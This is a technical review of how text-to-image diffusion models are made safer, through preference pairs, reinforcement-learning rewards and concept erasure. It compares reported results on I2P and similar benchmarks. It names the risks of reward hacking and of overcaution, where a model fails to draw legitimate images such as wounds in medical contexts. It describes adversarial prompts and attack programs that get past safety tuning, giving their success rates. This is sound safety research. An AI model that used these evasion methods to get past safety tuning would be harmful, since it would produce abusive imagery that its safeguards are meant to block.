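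Their loss adds a term for how closely each image matches the prompt in a shared embedding space, and passes the result through a kernel, a function that measures similarity. On SDXL, the average toxicity score was 0.31 before training, 0.19 after ordinary Diffusion-DPO and 0.12 after the best version of their method, which can need three to four times as much computation. The Diffusion-DPO result suggests that much of the improvement comes from the pairs alone.

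The evidence for the new loss is weaker. In the published formula for the best version, the kernel is largest when its input is zero. Without the embedding term, this happens when the model assigns equal likelihood to the hateful and non-hateful images. Maximizing the kernel would work against the purpose of the training, so either the code differs from the formula or the gain has another source. Prasad and colleagues also report about 25,000 prompts for both the whole dataset and the held-out test set, so it is unclear how they separated training from testing.

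### Whose standard of harm

Someone has to decide which image in a pair is better. In CoProV2, the list of concepts and the two instructions to the language model determined the choice for every user. Liu and colleagues' published examples include "Angry workers fighting police on the street", under illegal activity, and a picture of bleeding prisoners in a concentration camp, under hate. A news editor or a history teacher might have good reason to want either image. Another entry under hate lists "leftist" as the harmful concept.

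Lei and colleagues made the preferred image depend on the user. They simulated 1,000 people by sampling attributes such as age, religion and health, and had GPT-4.1-mini infer which kinds of content each person would allow or ban. Their dataset, Sage, contains 44,100 pairs. For a violent prompt, the harmless image is preferred if the simulated user bans violence, and the violent image is preferred if the user allows it. For a harmless prompt, the harmless image is always preferred. They also added a set of weights that lets the generator take the user's profile into account.

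On SDXL, 58.0% of images for Sage's prompts were unsafe before training. After training, the rate was 39.0% with the most permissive of five test profiles and 9.6% with the most restrictive. The profile mattered much less on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the rate fell from 50.5% to 25.6% with the most permissive profile and 20.3% with the most restrictive. Most of the reduction on that model therefore occurred even with the most permissive profile.

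In a separate test, GPT-4.1-mini classified 68% of SDXL's images as respecting the user's boundaries. Human experts largely agreed with these classifications. But GPT-4.1-mini had also generated the boundaries, so the figure measures how well SDXL followed that model's predictions of what an elderly religious person, for example, would accept. Lei and colleagues acknowledge the danger of stereotyping and recommend that real services let users choose their own settings.

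They also propose a minimum standard that no profile can switch off, for material such as child sexual abuse images. Deciding what else it should cover is harder. The three categories they would suppress for every user are illegal content, intellectual property infringement and political content, and the last could easily include satire.

A service could also set the standard for everyone who uses it. *DiSCO* (2026), which rewrites prompts and leaves the generator unchanged, compares images with reference pictures at several levels of harm and gives each level an adjustable weight. A product for children could then be stricter than one for adults. In Diffusion-DPO, the labels set the standard, so changing it means relabelling the pairs and retraining, unless the developer has built in a control such as Lei and colleagues' profiles.

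### What fixed pairs leave uncovered

Training on pairs also reduces some harms that the pairs leave out, but estimates of how much vary. Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard on 8,000 prompts about 200 new concepts, and the unsafe-output rate fell from 41% to 6%. Lei and colleagues' method cut the share of unsafe images for unseen concepts from 85.5% to 35.2%, and left 12.4% unsafe for familiar ones. Lei and colleagues used a vision-language model as the judge because Q16 and NudeNet miss harms such as propaganda. Liu and colleagues relied on those older classifiers, so their 6% may leave out harms that the classifiers miss.

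Some harms are difficult to express as a concept and a caption. Lei and colleagues mention visual symbolism, metaphor and content that is harmful only in a wider context. For example, a harmless object next to a particular flag may threaten one audience and mean nothing to another. A language model that writes captions around single words such as "knife" or "riot" will seldom produce such a case.

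The pairs also contain few examples of graphic images that the model should draw. In CoProV2, the preferred image is always the one without the harmful concept, so no pair teaches the model to draw a wound for a surgical textbook. Photo captions are a poor test for this overcaution because they rarely come near the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests. A better test would use benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, as *OVERT* does for refusals.

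A model may also retain what the pairs taught it not to show. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes research in which DPO taught language models to bypass harmful behaviour learned in pretraining but did not remove it. Nobody has shown that the same holds for denoisers, but AlignGuard's design makes it plausible, since the original weights stay frozen and the LoRA only adds to them. Liu and colleagues advise developers to merge the LoRA into the weights before release and withhold the original weights, so that users cannot detach the LoRA. This does little for models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose original weights are already public.

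Finally, the pairs stay fixed as the model changes. The original generator produced every image in CoProV2, so the rejected images show how that generator failed. As training suppresses those failures, the model may start to produce different kinds of harmful images, or harmless images with new defects, that no pair marks as worse. Training on the model's current outputs can catch these changes if something scores each new image.

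## Rewarding safe images during training

Reinforcement learning can score the images the model generates as it trains, but the reward has to favour a harmless image even when the prompt describes a harmful one. SafeDiffusion-R1, by Kumar and colleagues, builds such a reward from eight short phrases and an existing preference model.

### A safety direction

The preference model is HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on human rankings. It turns any image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that forms a vector of length 1. The dot product of two embeddings measures how well they match. Kumar and colleagues wrote five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". They averaged the embeddings of each set, subtracted the unsafe average from the safe one and scaled the result to length 1. This vector, v, is the safety direction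 and stays fixed throughout training.

For each prompt, the program calculates z_c · v, where z_c is the prompt's embedding. A negative result means that the prompt is closer to the unsafe phrases. The program then shifts the prompt's embedding towards safety before comparing it with the image's embedding, z_x:

r = z_x · (z_c + αv) / ‖z_c + αv‖

Here α sets the size of the shift and was 0.5 in the experiments. For all other prompts, the reward is the ordinary match, z_x · z_c. GRPO then uses these rewards to update the denoiser. The denoiser still receives the original prompt, so it learns to respond to a hostile prompt with an image that fits a safer version of that prompt.

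Multiplying out the formula shows what the shift does:

r = (z_x · z_c + α · z_x · v) / ‖z_c + αv‖

The denominator is the same for every image from one prompt, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In effect, the steered reward is the prompt match plus α times the image's own closeness to safety. This makes the same trade-off as a reward that subtracts a harm penalty.

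Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explicit image has a match of 0.30 and a safety value of −0.10, while a clothed version has 0.27 and 0.06. With α = 0.5, the match plus α times the safety value is 0.25 for the explicit image and 0.30 for the clothed one, so training favours the clothed version. If α were below about 0.19, training would favour the explicit one.

The prompt check can miss hostile prompts that use coded wording. If HPSv2 classifies such a prompt as safe, the reward is the ordinary match between prompt and image, which favours the harmful image. The paper's pseudocode omits the check and shifts every prompt, which would solve this problem but also alter the reward for harmless prompts.

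### Results on Stable Diffusion v1.4

Kumar and colleagues trained a LoRA with about 2.4 million weights, less than 0.3% of the denoiser's size. They used about 1,900 prompts for nudity, written by the language model Grok, and more than 7,100 harmless prompts in the style of GenEval. In the main experiments, they generated 16 images per prompt. They tested the trained model on I2P, using Q16 to detect inappropriate images and NudeNet to count exposed body parts.

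The paper's summary reports that inappropriate images fell from 48.9% to 18.07% and nudity detections from 646 to 15, but these figures come from two different models. The second model's reward used only unsafe phrases.

| Measure on I2P | Original model | Safe and unsafe phrases | Unsafe phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inappropriate images | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| Hate | 44.2% | 16.02% | 30.74% |
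| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.12% | 39.56% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 17.33% | 32.01% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 15.86% | 36.83% |
| Sexual | 60.2% | 11.60% | 27.18% |
| Shocking | 59.5% | 14.60% | 26.17% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.00% | 40.44% |
| Exposed body parts | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Female breasts, genitals and buttocks only | 258 | 3 | 3 |

The model trained with both sets of phrases is better. The whole difference between the NudeNet totals of 31 and 15 comes from feet, bellies, armpits and male chests. The two models are equal on the more explicit categories.

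Small differences in these totals mean little. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) reports 743 detections before training, almost 100 more than Kumar's team found with the same original model, prompts and NudeNet threshold.

The main model improved in all seven categories, although its hostile training prompts were about nudity. Its sexual rate fell by about four-fifths, and its rates for harassment and illegal activity fell by about a third. Kumar's team present this as generalization beyond the training topic. But the safe phrases include "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and one that mentions gore and weapons, so the reward covered more than nudity, which may explain the broader improvement. The model trained without safe phrases improved much less outside sexual content, and its rates for harassment and illegal activity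 rose slightly, which supports this explanation.

In the same comparison, AlignGuard, the preference-pair method, has an overall rate of 19.82%, close to the new method's 18.07%. But its listed rates cover only five of the seven categories, and they range from 20.7% to 33.33%. The overall rate is lower than all five, so it can't be their average, and this comparison doesn't settle which method is safer.

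The effect on ordinary images was mixed. The GenEval score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%, mostly because accuracy on prompts with two objects rose from 39.65% to 61.36%, but counting got slightly worse. The training included thousands of harmless prompts similar to GenEval's. A model trained only on the nudity prompts reached 44.12%, so most of the improvement came from the harmless prompts.

On ordinary photo captions, FID worsened from 37.35 to 52.28. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated images, which differ from the reference photographs. Using the ordinary HPSv2 score for harmless prompts may also have contributed, since Hong's team found that training on that score made another generator's colours unrealistic.

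### Other rewards and other phrases

Kumar and colleagues also compared their reward with simpler ones on nudity prompts. NudeNet gave each image an unsafe score, which they averaged.

| Reward | Average unsafe score | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
| Match with harmless prompts, penalty for match with unsafe ones | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
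| The same, plus a penalty from LLaVA | 0.151 | 28.44 | 103.40 |
| Penalty for match with unsafe prompts only | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
| Steered reward | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

The penalty alone nearly eliminated nudity, but the model collapsed and produced structureless images that matched no prompt. Only the steered reward achieved a lower unsafe score, and it lost little quality. The run in the second row used about 7,000 harmless prompts. With 100,000, the unsafe score was 0.816, so adding harmless prompts did not make up for a weak safety signal.

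The results depend heavily on the choice of phrases. When the team replaced the short list with a longer, more varied one written by ChatGPT, the GenEval score fell to 10.8. Varying the training prompts worked better. With more than 30,000 prompts from AlignGuard's dataset, the score was 48.8 and the nudity rate was 0.5%. A developer who adapts the method to another kind of harm would have to find suitable phrases by trial and error, and check the model's output on harmless prompts each time.

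### Hostile prompts, an old model and a related judge

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its sampler, the procedure that carries out the denoising steps. Kumar and colleagues tried nine samplers on 2,258 nudity prompts, and the fully trained model's unsafe score was near zero with every sampler.

They did not test images from prompts optimized to defeat the training. They did reword prompts with synonyms, fewer keywords or negation, but measured only how the shift moved the prompts' embeddings, which was towards safety in every case. This shows that the reward would work sensibly on reworded prompts, but not what images the denoiser would generate from them.

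The closest available evidence comes from Vysotskyi and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to maximize 1 − p, where p is a harm classifier's probability that the image is explicit. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the final reward from each noisy grid, so that training could compare the actual reward with this prediction at every step. The trained model had 40 nudity detections on I2P. On a separate set of nudity prompts, none produced nudity at first, but 9.67% did after an attack program rewrote them. With ESD, a concept-erasure method, the same attack raised the rate from 20.42% to 76.05%. Reinforcement learning can therefore resist one known attack fairly well, but this result covers only nudity and uses a different reward. The team says that stronger attacks remain an open question and warns that a poor classifier could lead to reward hacking.

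The base model also limits what SafeDiffusion-R1 shows, because Stable Diffusion v1.4 readily produced explicit images. A newer model with filtered training data has less nudity to remove, and its remaining failures may be harder to correct. Kumar's team did not test such a model. Flow-GRPO could apply the same reward to one, but it is unknown whether the same phrases would work.

A more basic limitation is that the reward represents safety as one direction, so it can't make exceptions for context, such as medical images. The test behind the 18.07% figure is also not independent of the reward, because Q16 and HPSv2 both use CLIP. If CLIP misses harmful content in an image, the image could score well on both the reward and the test. NudeNet is a separate detector of body parts, so the evidence is stronger for nudity than for the other six categories.

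### When every image in a group is unsafe

If a judge only labels images "safe" or "unsafe" and every image in a GRPO group is unsafe, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is an exploration problem because the model has to produce a safe image by chance before training can reinforce it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, worked out the chance of a useful group for language models, and the same formula applies to images. If each output is safe with probability p, a group of G outputs contains both kinds with probability

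P = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 16 images per prompt, the chance that at least one is safe is 56% when 5% of the model's images for that prompt are safe, but only 15% when 1% are. The model therefore gets the least training on the prompts that most often produce harmful images.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe. On difficult prompts, the unsafe answers became more varied but not much rarer. The researchers attribute this to a term, commonly added to the training goal, that rewards variety. When the safety signal vanishes, this term still spreads the model's probability over more answers, most of them unsafe.

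A graded score avoids exact ties but can still lead training to reinforce explicit images. Suppose four images are equally explicit, and their steered rewards are 0.300, 0.302, 0.304 and 0.306 because some fit the prompt slightly better. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then strongly reinforces the explicit image that best matches the prompt. The update improves safety only if differences in explicitness outweigh differences in prompt match.

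SafeDiffusion-R1's results suggest that they often do. The original model's average unsafe score on nudity prompts was 0.99, so with a yes-or-no judge, most groups would have contained no safe image. Training still lowered the score to 0.002. A plausible explanation is that slightly less explicit images earned slightly higher rewards, so each update made still safer images more likely. What the model learned on easier prompts could also have carried over to harder ones. This remains an inference, because Kumar's team did not report how many groups were uniformly unsafe. Their program also gave all images in a batch the same starting noise, which probably made the groups less varied.

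Another solution is to give the model a safe example. In addition to using GRPO, Chen and colleagues trained their language models to reproduce a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt. For one model, Qwen3-4B, the average safety error (which includes unnecessary refusals) was 22.58% before training, 24.94% after ordinary GRPO and 1.69% with their full method. That method has several other parts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reference answers alone.

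*EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) takes whole denoising sequences that the model produced for a safe prompt, such as "fully-dressed person", and trains the model to follow them when the prompt is "nudity". All the examples are safe from the start, so no reward model is needed to score them. As with preference pairs, the developer has to choose the substitute in advance.

### Correcting only the offending region

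Exploration is less of an obstacle if the harm classifier can provide a signal for how to change each pixel. *Focus-N-Fix* (Xing, Saha and colleagues, 2025), developed mainly at Google, uses this signal by passing the reward back through the network, as Clark's team did, so it can learn from a single unsafe image. With that approach, the model may replace the whole picture to fix one part of it, a side effect that *Focus-N-Fix* also addresses.

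For each training prompt, the original and the tuned model generate an image from the same starting noise. A classifier scores the tuned image for explicit content, and the reward r is the negative of that score. The program also traces the classifier's score for the original image back to the pixels that influenced it most. These pixels, with a margin around them, form a mask M, which is 1 in the offending region and 0 elsewhere. Training maximizes

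J = r(x) − β · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (x_orig − x)‖

where x is the tuned model's image, x_orig is the original's, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The second term penalizes changes outside the mask, so the model is free to add clothing to a figure but not to redraw the beach behind it. The program adjusts a LoRA through the last two denoising steps. After training, the model needs neither the classifier nor the mask.

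Xing and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 50,000 neutral prompts that tended to produce sexualized images. They then chose 100 test prompts that had led the original model to produce such images, and 11 people compared each new image with the original. An image counted as better or worse only if the votes differed by a clear margin.

| Method | Safety improved | Safety worsened | Prompt match or visual quality worsened |
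|---|---|---|---|
| Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |
| Same reward without the mask | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Steering from *Safe Latent Diffusion* | 63% | 8% | 41% |

Using a mask to limit changes to the offending region improved both safety and quality. On a standard measure of visual difference, where 0 means identical, the images differed from the originals by 0.18 with the mask and 0.59 without it. One likely reason safety improved is that a model restricted to that region has fewer ways to raise the score without removing the problem.

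These figures come from human judgements, which makes them more convincing than a score from the training classifier, but they don't measure how often the model produces unsafe images. An improved image may still be too sexual. The test prompts were neutral, such as "A statue of a mermaid", where the user probably didn't want nudity. Xing's team did not measure how the model responds to hostile prompts asking for nudity, and they give only examples of results for violence and for the newer SDXL. Their published failures include "Beautiful Asian Woman". Schramowski's team similarly found that "japanese body" was associated with nudity.

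The method also depends on the harm being confined to part of the image, such as a bare chest or a wound. If the whole scene is harmful, the mask covers everything and the protection disappears.

### Training a controller instead of the generator

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, by Han and Lee, freezes the generator and uses the reward to train only a controller of about 0.8 million weights, or 0.9 million for Stable Diffusion 3. Before the controller is trained, a separate probe network of about 0.4 million weights learns to estimate from a half-finished grid how unsafe the final image will be.

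On the older models, the controller acts at every fifth of 50 denoising steps. It receives the probe's estimate and a summary of the current grid, and returns a number a between 0 and 1. The program then changes the denoiser's noise estimate:

ε̃ = ε − 3 · a · d

Here d is the part of the prompt's influence that points in the same direction as an unsafe concept. When a = 0, generation continues as usual, and when a = 1, the program suppresses d as strongly as it can. The controller receives a reward whenever the probe's estimate falls, minus a penalty for intervening and for moving far from the original path. The program adds these intermediate rewards to the reward for the finished image. Without them, the unsafe-output rate on ordinary I2P prompts was 31% instead of 19%.

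Han and Lee trained on 1,400 prompts from I2P and 1,400 ordinary photo captions. They tested on 647 other I2P prompts and on adversarial versions of those prompts produced by four published attack methods. They also evaluated with Q16, which was not used in training, to check that the controller had not merely learned to satisfy the judges in its reward.

| Model and judge | I2P prompts: before → after | Hostile versions: before → after |
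|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, training judges | 41% → 21% | 49% → 17% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Q16 | 43% → 20% | 51% → 18% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, training judges | 44% → 23% | 52% → 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, Q16 | 45% → 22% | 53% → 18% |

The reductions hold on a flow-matching model and under an independent judge, which SafeDiffusion-R1 did not show. But much of the benefit comes from steering itself. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the strongest setting of Schramowski's method, which involves no training, reached 23% on I2P and 20% on the hostile versions. The controller has a clearer advantage in image quality, with an FID of 15.76 compared with 18.79 for Schramowski's method and 14.43 for the original model. Its results are also sensitive to the timing of its checks, as acting at every sixth step instead of every fifth raised the unsafe-output rate from 21% to 34%.

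The controller's largest safety advantage came when an attacker switched from a safe prompt to a hostile one halfway through generation and also altered the grid. The unsafe-output rate was 33% with the controller, 58% with Schramowski's steering and 72% with neither. But an attacker would need control over the program that runs the model to do this, and could then turn the controller off. The original denoiser would then produce the same harmful images as before.

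## Erasing concepts from the denoiser or the text encoder

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer generates a named concept, such as nudity or one painter's style. The model's own response to the concept's name provides the training target, so no reward is needed. Early methods changed the denoiser. Several later ones retrain the text encoder and leave the denoiser unchanged, and for a while this seemed to suppress nudity with almost no harm to other images.

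### Training the denoiser away from a word

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). They wanted a model that makes an image less likely the more strongly the original model connects it with the concept c:

P_θ(x) ∝ P\*(x) / P\*(c | x)^η

Here P\* is the original model and η sets the strength of the erasure. Taking gradients and applying Bayes' rule turns this goal into a target for the denoiser. When the prompt is the concept's name, the tuned denoiser should predict

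ε_target = ε\*(x_t) − η · [ ε\*(x_t, c) − ε\*(x_t) ]

where ε\* is the prediction of a frozen copy of the original. The bracket holds the difference that the concept's name makes to that prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of this difference to move the image towards the prompt, and ESD subtracts it. Suppose that for one number in the grid the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "nudity". With η = 1 the target is −0.1, and with η = 3 it is −0.7.

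At each training step, the tuned model partly denoises an image using the concept's name as the prompt. The frozen copy makes its two predictions on that image, and the program adjusts the tuned denoiser to reduce the squared distance between its own prediction and the target. Gandikota and colleagues needed no training images and only 1,000 updates.

The effect of erasure also depends on which weights are changed. Cross-attention depends directly on the words of the prompt, so a version called ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention weights, mainly affects prompts that name the concept. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x left other painters' styles largely intact. Nudity often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the version used to erase it, ESD-u, changes the other weights instead.

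On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD-u cut that number to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained for 150,000 GPU-hours on filtered data, produced 417. Stronger ESD-u settings erased more nudity but made a classifier less accurate at recognizing ordinary objects in the model's images.

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
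|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Erasing whole object classes worked less well. Across ten classes, the classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from an average of 78.2% to 12.6%, but its accuracy on the other nine also fell, to 63.2%. After the team erased "church", the model tended to keep drawing churches without the crosses, and the classifier still recognized 54% of them.

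ESD's formula uses noise predictions, and *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls it incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) has since described a version of the loss for such models that uses velocities instead. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in flow-matching models as a reward to optimize.

### Solving for new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a calculation. In each cross-attention layer, two matrices convert a word's embedding into numbers that determine where in the grid the word acts and what it contributes. Unified concept editing (UCE) looks for a new matrix W that treats each unwanted concept c_i as if it were a harmless one, c_i\*, and treats a list of protected concepts c_j as before:

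minimize Σ_i ‖W c_i − W_old c_i\*‖² + Σ_j ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

This problem has an exact solution that takes under a minute to compute. The team erased an artist by mapping the artist's name to "art", and moderated nudity by mapping "nudity" to an empty prompt.

The edits take little compute, but they all change the same matrix, and image quality drops sharply when there are too many. After erasing 100 artists, the model had an FID of 15.09, compared with 14.49 for the original (lower is better). After 500, the FID was 72.40 and CLIPScore had fallen from 31.32 to 21.06. AlignGuard reports a similar collapse with 723 concepts.

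According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any model with linear cross-attention projections. The same paper describes MACE, which trains a separate LoRA for each concept, merges them by formula and can erase up to 100 concepts at once. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) removed ten objects together from a newer model, Z-Image, with results on other prompts close to the original model's. It replaced each object with a named substitute, such as a cat with a dog and wine with milk. These are easy cases, since a cat looks much the same in every prompt and there is no need to judge which images of cats are acceptable.

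### Changing what the denoiser receives

A developer can also erase a concept from the text encoder, since every prompt passes through it. This leaves the denoiser unchanged but changes the embeddings it receives for unsafe prompts.

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, retrained CLIP, which supplies the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They fine-tuned a language model to rewrite ordinary photo captions in unsafe forms and had an image generator draw the results. This gave them 165,000 sets, each with a safe caption and image and an unsafe caption and image. If t is a safe caption, t⁺ its unsafe version, T₀ the original encoder and T the new one, training aims for

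T(t⁺) ≈ T(t) ≈ T₀(t)

One group of losses moves the unsafe caption's embedding towards those of the safe caption and the safe image, and another keeps the embeddings of safe captions where they were. With the new encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the unsafe-output rate fell from 26.2% to 3.6% on test prompts from the same dataset, but only from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P. The drop was probably smaller on I2P because its prompts came from real users, whereas one language model had written both the training and the test captions.

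Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, gave up on a safe destination and simply pushed unsafe prompts away from their old embeddings. If τ is the original encoder and τ_s the new one, they minimize

average distance between τ_s(p) and τ(p) + λ · average | cos( τ_s(q), τ(q) ) |

where p runs over 30,000 safe prompts and q over 30,000 unsafe ones. The cosine is zero when the new embedding is at right angles to the old. The team used it because harm depended mostly on an embedding's direction. In a separate test, rotating the embeddings removed 99.3% of exposed body parts, while lengthening them by an equally large change removed 35.7%.

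On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeText removed at least 98.4% of exposed body parts on every set of unsafe prompts, including three sets from attack programs, while ESD removed between 68% and 87%. SafeText also changed images for safe prompts less, with a visual difference from the originals of about 0.21, compared with 0.50 for ESD. However, its loss doesn't specify what an unsafe prompt's new embedding should mean, so developers don't choose what the model generates instead.

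*Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) introduces Distorting Embedding Space (DES). For each unsafe prompt, DES finds the safe prompt with the least similar embedding, subtracts the direction of the word "nudity" from that embedding, and trains the text encoder to map the unsafe prompt to the result. Other losses train the encoder to preserve the embeddings of safe prompts and to map "nudity" to the embedding of an empty prompt. Training takes 90 seconds. Ahn and Jung reported that adversarial prompts succeeded 0.52% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 9.47% on the newer FLUX.1, with FID and CLIPScore comparable to the original models'.

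### What FID and CLIPScore missed

FID and CLIPScore cannot establish that the model still draws the right things. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests this with questions about each image. A language model lists the elements of the prompt and writes questions about each one. For "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the questions include what animal is in the picture and whether it is wet. A second model discards questions whose answers don't follow from the prompt, and a vision-language model answers the rest from the generated image. The score is the share of correct answers. The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgements, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

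In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran this test on safety-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a newer model, Qwen-3-32B, to answer the questions. Besides DES and Safe-CLIP, they tested AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder with ESD's loss while attacking it, and three methods that edit the denoiser (RECE, STEREO and MACE). The table also includes SAGE, their own improvement on DES. The last column gives the share of hostile prompts that still produced nudity, averaged over four prompt sets from attack programs and the sexual prompts in I2P.

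| Method | Part changed | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | Hostile prompts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| DES | Text encoder | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 38.1% |
| RECE | Denoiser | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 18.1% |
| STEREO | Denoiser | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 2.5% |
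| MACE | Denoiser | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 7.4% |
| SAGE | Text encoder | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 1.2% |

DES had a better FID than the original model and lost only one point of CLIPScore, but its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, a relative drop of 6.2%. Accuracy fell unevenly, by 13.0 points on questions about food and 9.1 on materials, but by only 1.2 on spatial relations. The average over four of GenEval's skills also fell, from 60.8 to 56.7.

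FID was the more misleading of the two older measures. ESD had also improved it, and Gandikota and colleagues suggested that this was because the reference photographs contain no nudity, so a model that avoids nudity can produce images more like them even if it has lost something else. CLIPScore did better than the word "illusion" implies, since sorting the table by it gives exactly the same order as sorting by TIFA. But a one-point drop in CLIPScore looks negligible, and the score doesn't show which categories were damaged. When Yousaf and colleagues calculated DES's CLIPScore for each category of question, it was nearly constant, even for food.

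The table's very low scores for Safe-CLIP may partly reflect how the team set it up, since the same paper reports a CLIPScore of 25.73 for it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4. But the general finding has separate support from *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026), which found that aggressive erasure often makes models worse at combining elements in neutral prompts.

### Crowded embeddings

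Yousaf and colleagues looked for the cause in the text encoder. They took the embeddings z of harmless prompts, scaled each to length 1, and measured their spread as the average squared distance from their mean:

S = average of ‖z − z̄‖²

The ratio of the tuned encoder's spread to the original's was 0.80 for DES and about 0.72 for AdvUnlearn. A ratio below 1 means that the prompts have moved closer together. A second measure compares each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after tuning, dividing the number found in both lists by the number found in either. If a prompt keeps three of its five neighbours, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. The average overlap for DES was 0.52.

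This happens even though DES explicitly trains safe prompts to stay in place, because the loss treats each prompt separately and small shifts can add up. Suppose two embeddings are 10 degrees apart and each moves 5 degrees towards the other. Each still has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with its old position, which the loss would hardly penalize, but the denoiser can no longer distinguish the two prompts.

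Within DES, the question categories that contracted most also lost the most accuracy. The drop in TIFA had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap. Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68. It remains unexplained why training against nudity should crowd food prompts in particular.

These correlations are strong, but they come from about a dozen categories under a single method, and an extreme case such as food can dominate a set that small. The relationship is weaker across methods. AdvUnlearn's neighbour overlap of 0.50 is almost the same as DES's, but its TIFA score is 8.5 points lower. Contraction also can't explain the losses of MACE and STEREO, because they edit the denoiser and don't change the prompt embeddings. It is at most one of several ways that erasure can damage a model.

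### SAGE

An experiment gives better evidence than the correlations. If contraction causes the damage, preventing it should restore the score. Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization (SAGE) adds two losses to DES. The first penalizes any fall in spread below the original value S₀:

L_spread = max(0, S₀ − S)

There is no penalty for spreading out further. The second loss protects relationships between prompts. For each harmless prompt, the program finds the 15 most similar prompts under the original encoder, then measures their similarity to that prompt under both the old and new encoders. The loss is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of similarities. If "three dogs" was originally closer to "three golden retrievers" than "two golden retrievers" was, it should therefore stay closer.

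Restoring the old relationships can also restore unsafe ones, because even harmless prompts have some similarity to "nudity" in the original encoder. Yousaf and colleagues therefore add the embedding of "nudity" to each new embedding before calculating the similarities. In a smaller test, omitting this step raised the average success rate of hostile prompts from 1.1% to 4.3%, and the success rate of one attack from 2.8% to 14.0%.

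| Added to DES | Spread ratio kept up | Neighbours kept | TIFA | Hostile prompts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| Spread loss | Yes | No | 74.5 | 1.1% |
| Neighbour loss | No | Yes | 76.0 | 1.7% |
| Both (SAGE) | Yes | Yes | 75.4 | 1.2% |

Each loss term restored most of what DES had lost, which supports the diagnosis for this method. The neighbour loss alone did best on TIFA, so the order of the prompts may matter more than their overall spread. But each version was tested only once, with one image per prompt, so differences of half a point may be chance. Both losses also keep the encoder closer to its original state, which by itself could explain some of the benefit.

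With both losses, SAGE's TIFA score was within 0.9 points of the original model's, and hostile prompts succeeded 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.6% for the original model. SAGE also withstood an attack that had access to the model's weights. Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 84.5% of the original model's images under that attack and 1.3% of SAGE's.

SAGE's results are weaker outside the main test. On 100 long prompts, averaging 66 words, GPT-4o gave the original model 56.1, SAGE 53.0 (a relative loss of over 5%) and DES 44.5. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE's TIFA score was 3.4 points below the original model's, about the same loss as AlignGuard's. Hostile prompts still succeeded against SAGE 12.2% of the time on average, and 30.8% of the time on one set, compared with an average of 36.5% for AlignGuard.

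The near-zero loss of performance also applies only to erasing nudity. When Yousaf and colleagues extended the training to violence, hate and other harms on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average unsafe-output rate fell from 30.1% to 1.4%, but CLIPScore fell from 26.5 to 24.9. DES had a smaller drop in CLIPScore when its TIFA score fell, and Yousaf and colleagues report no TIFA score for the extended version.

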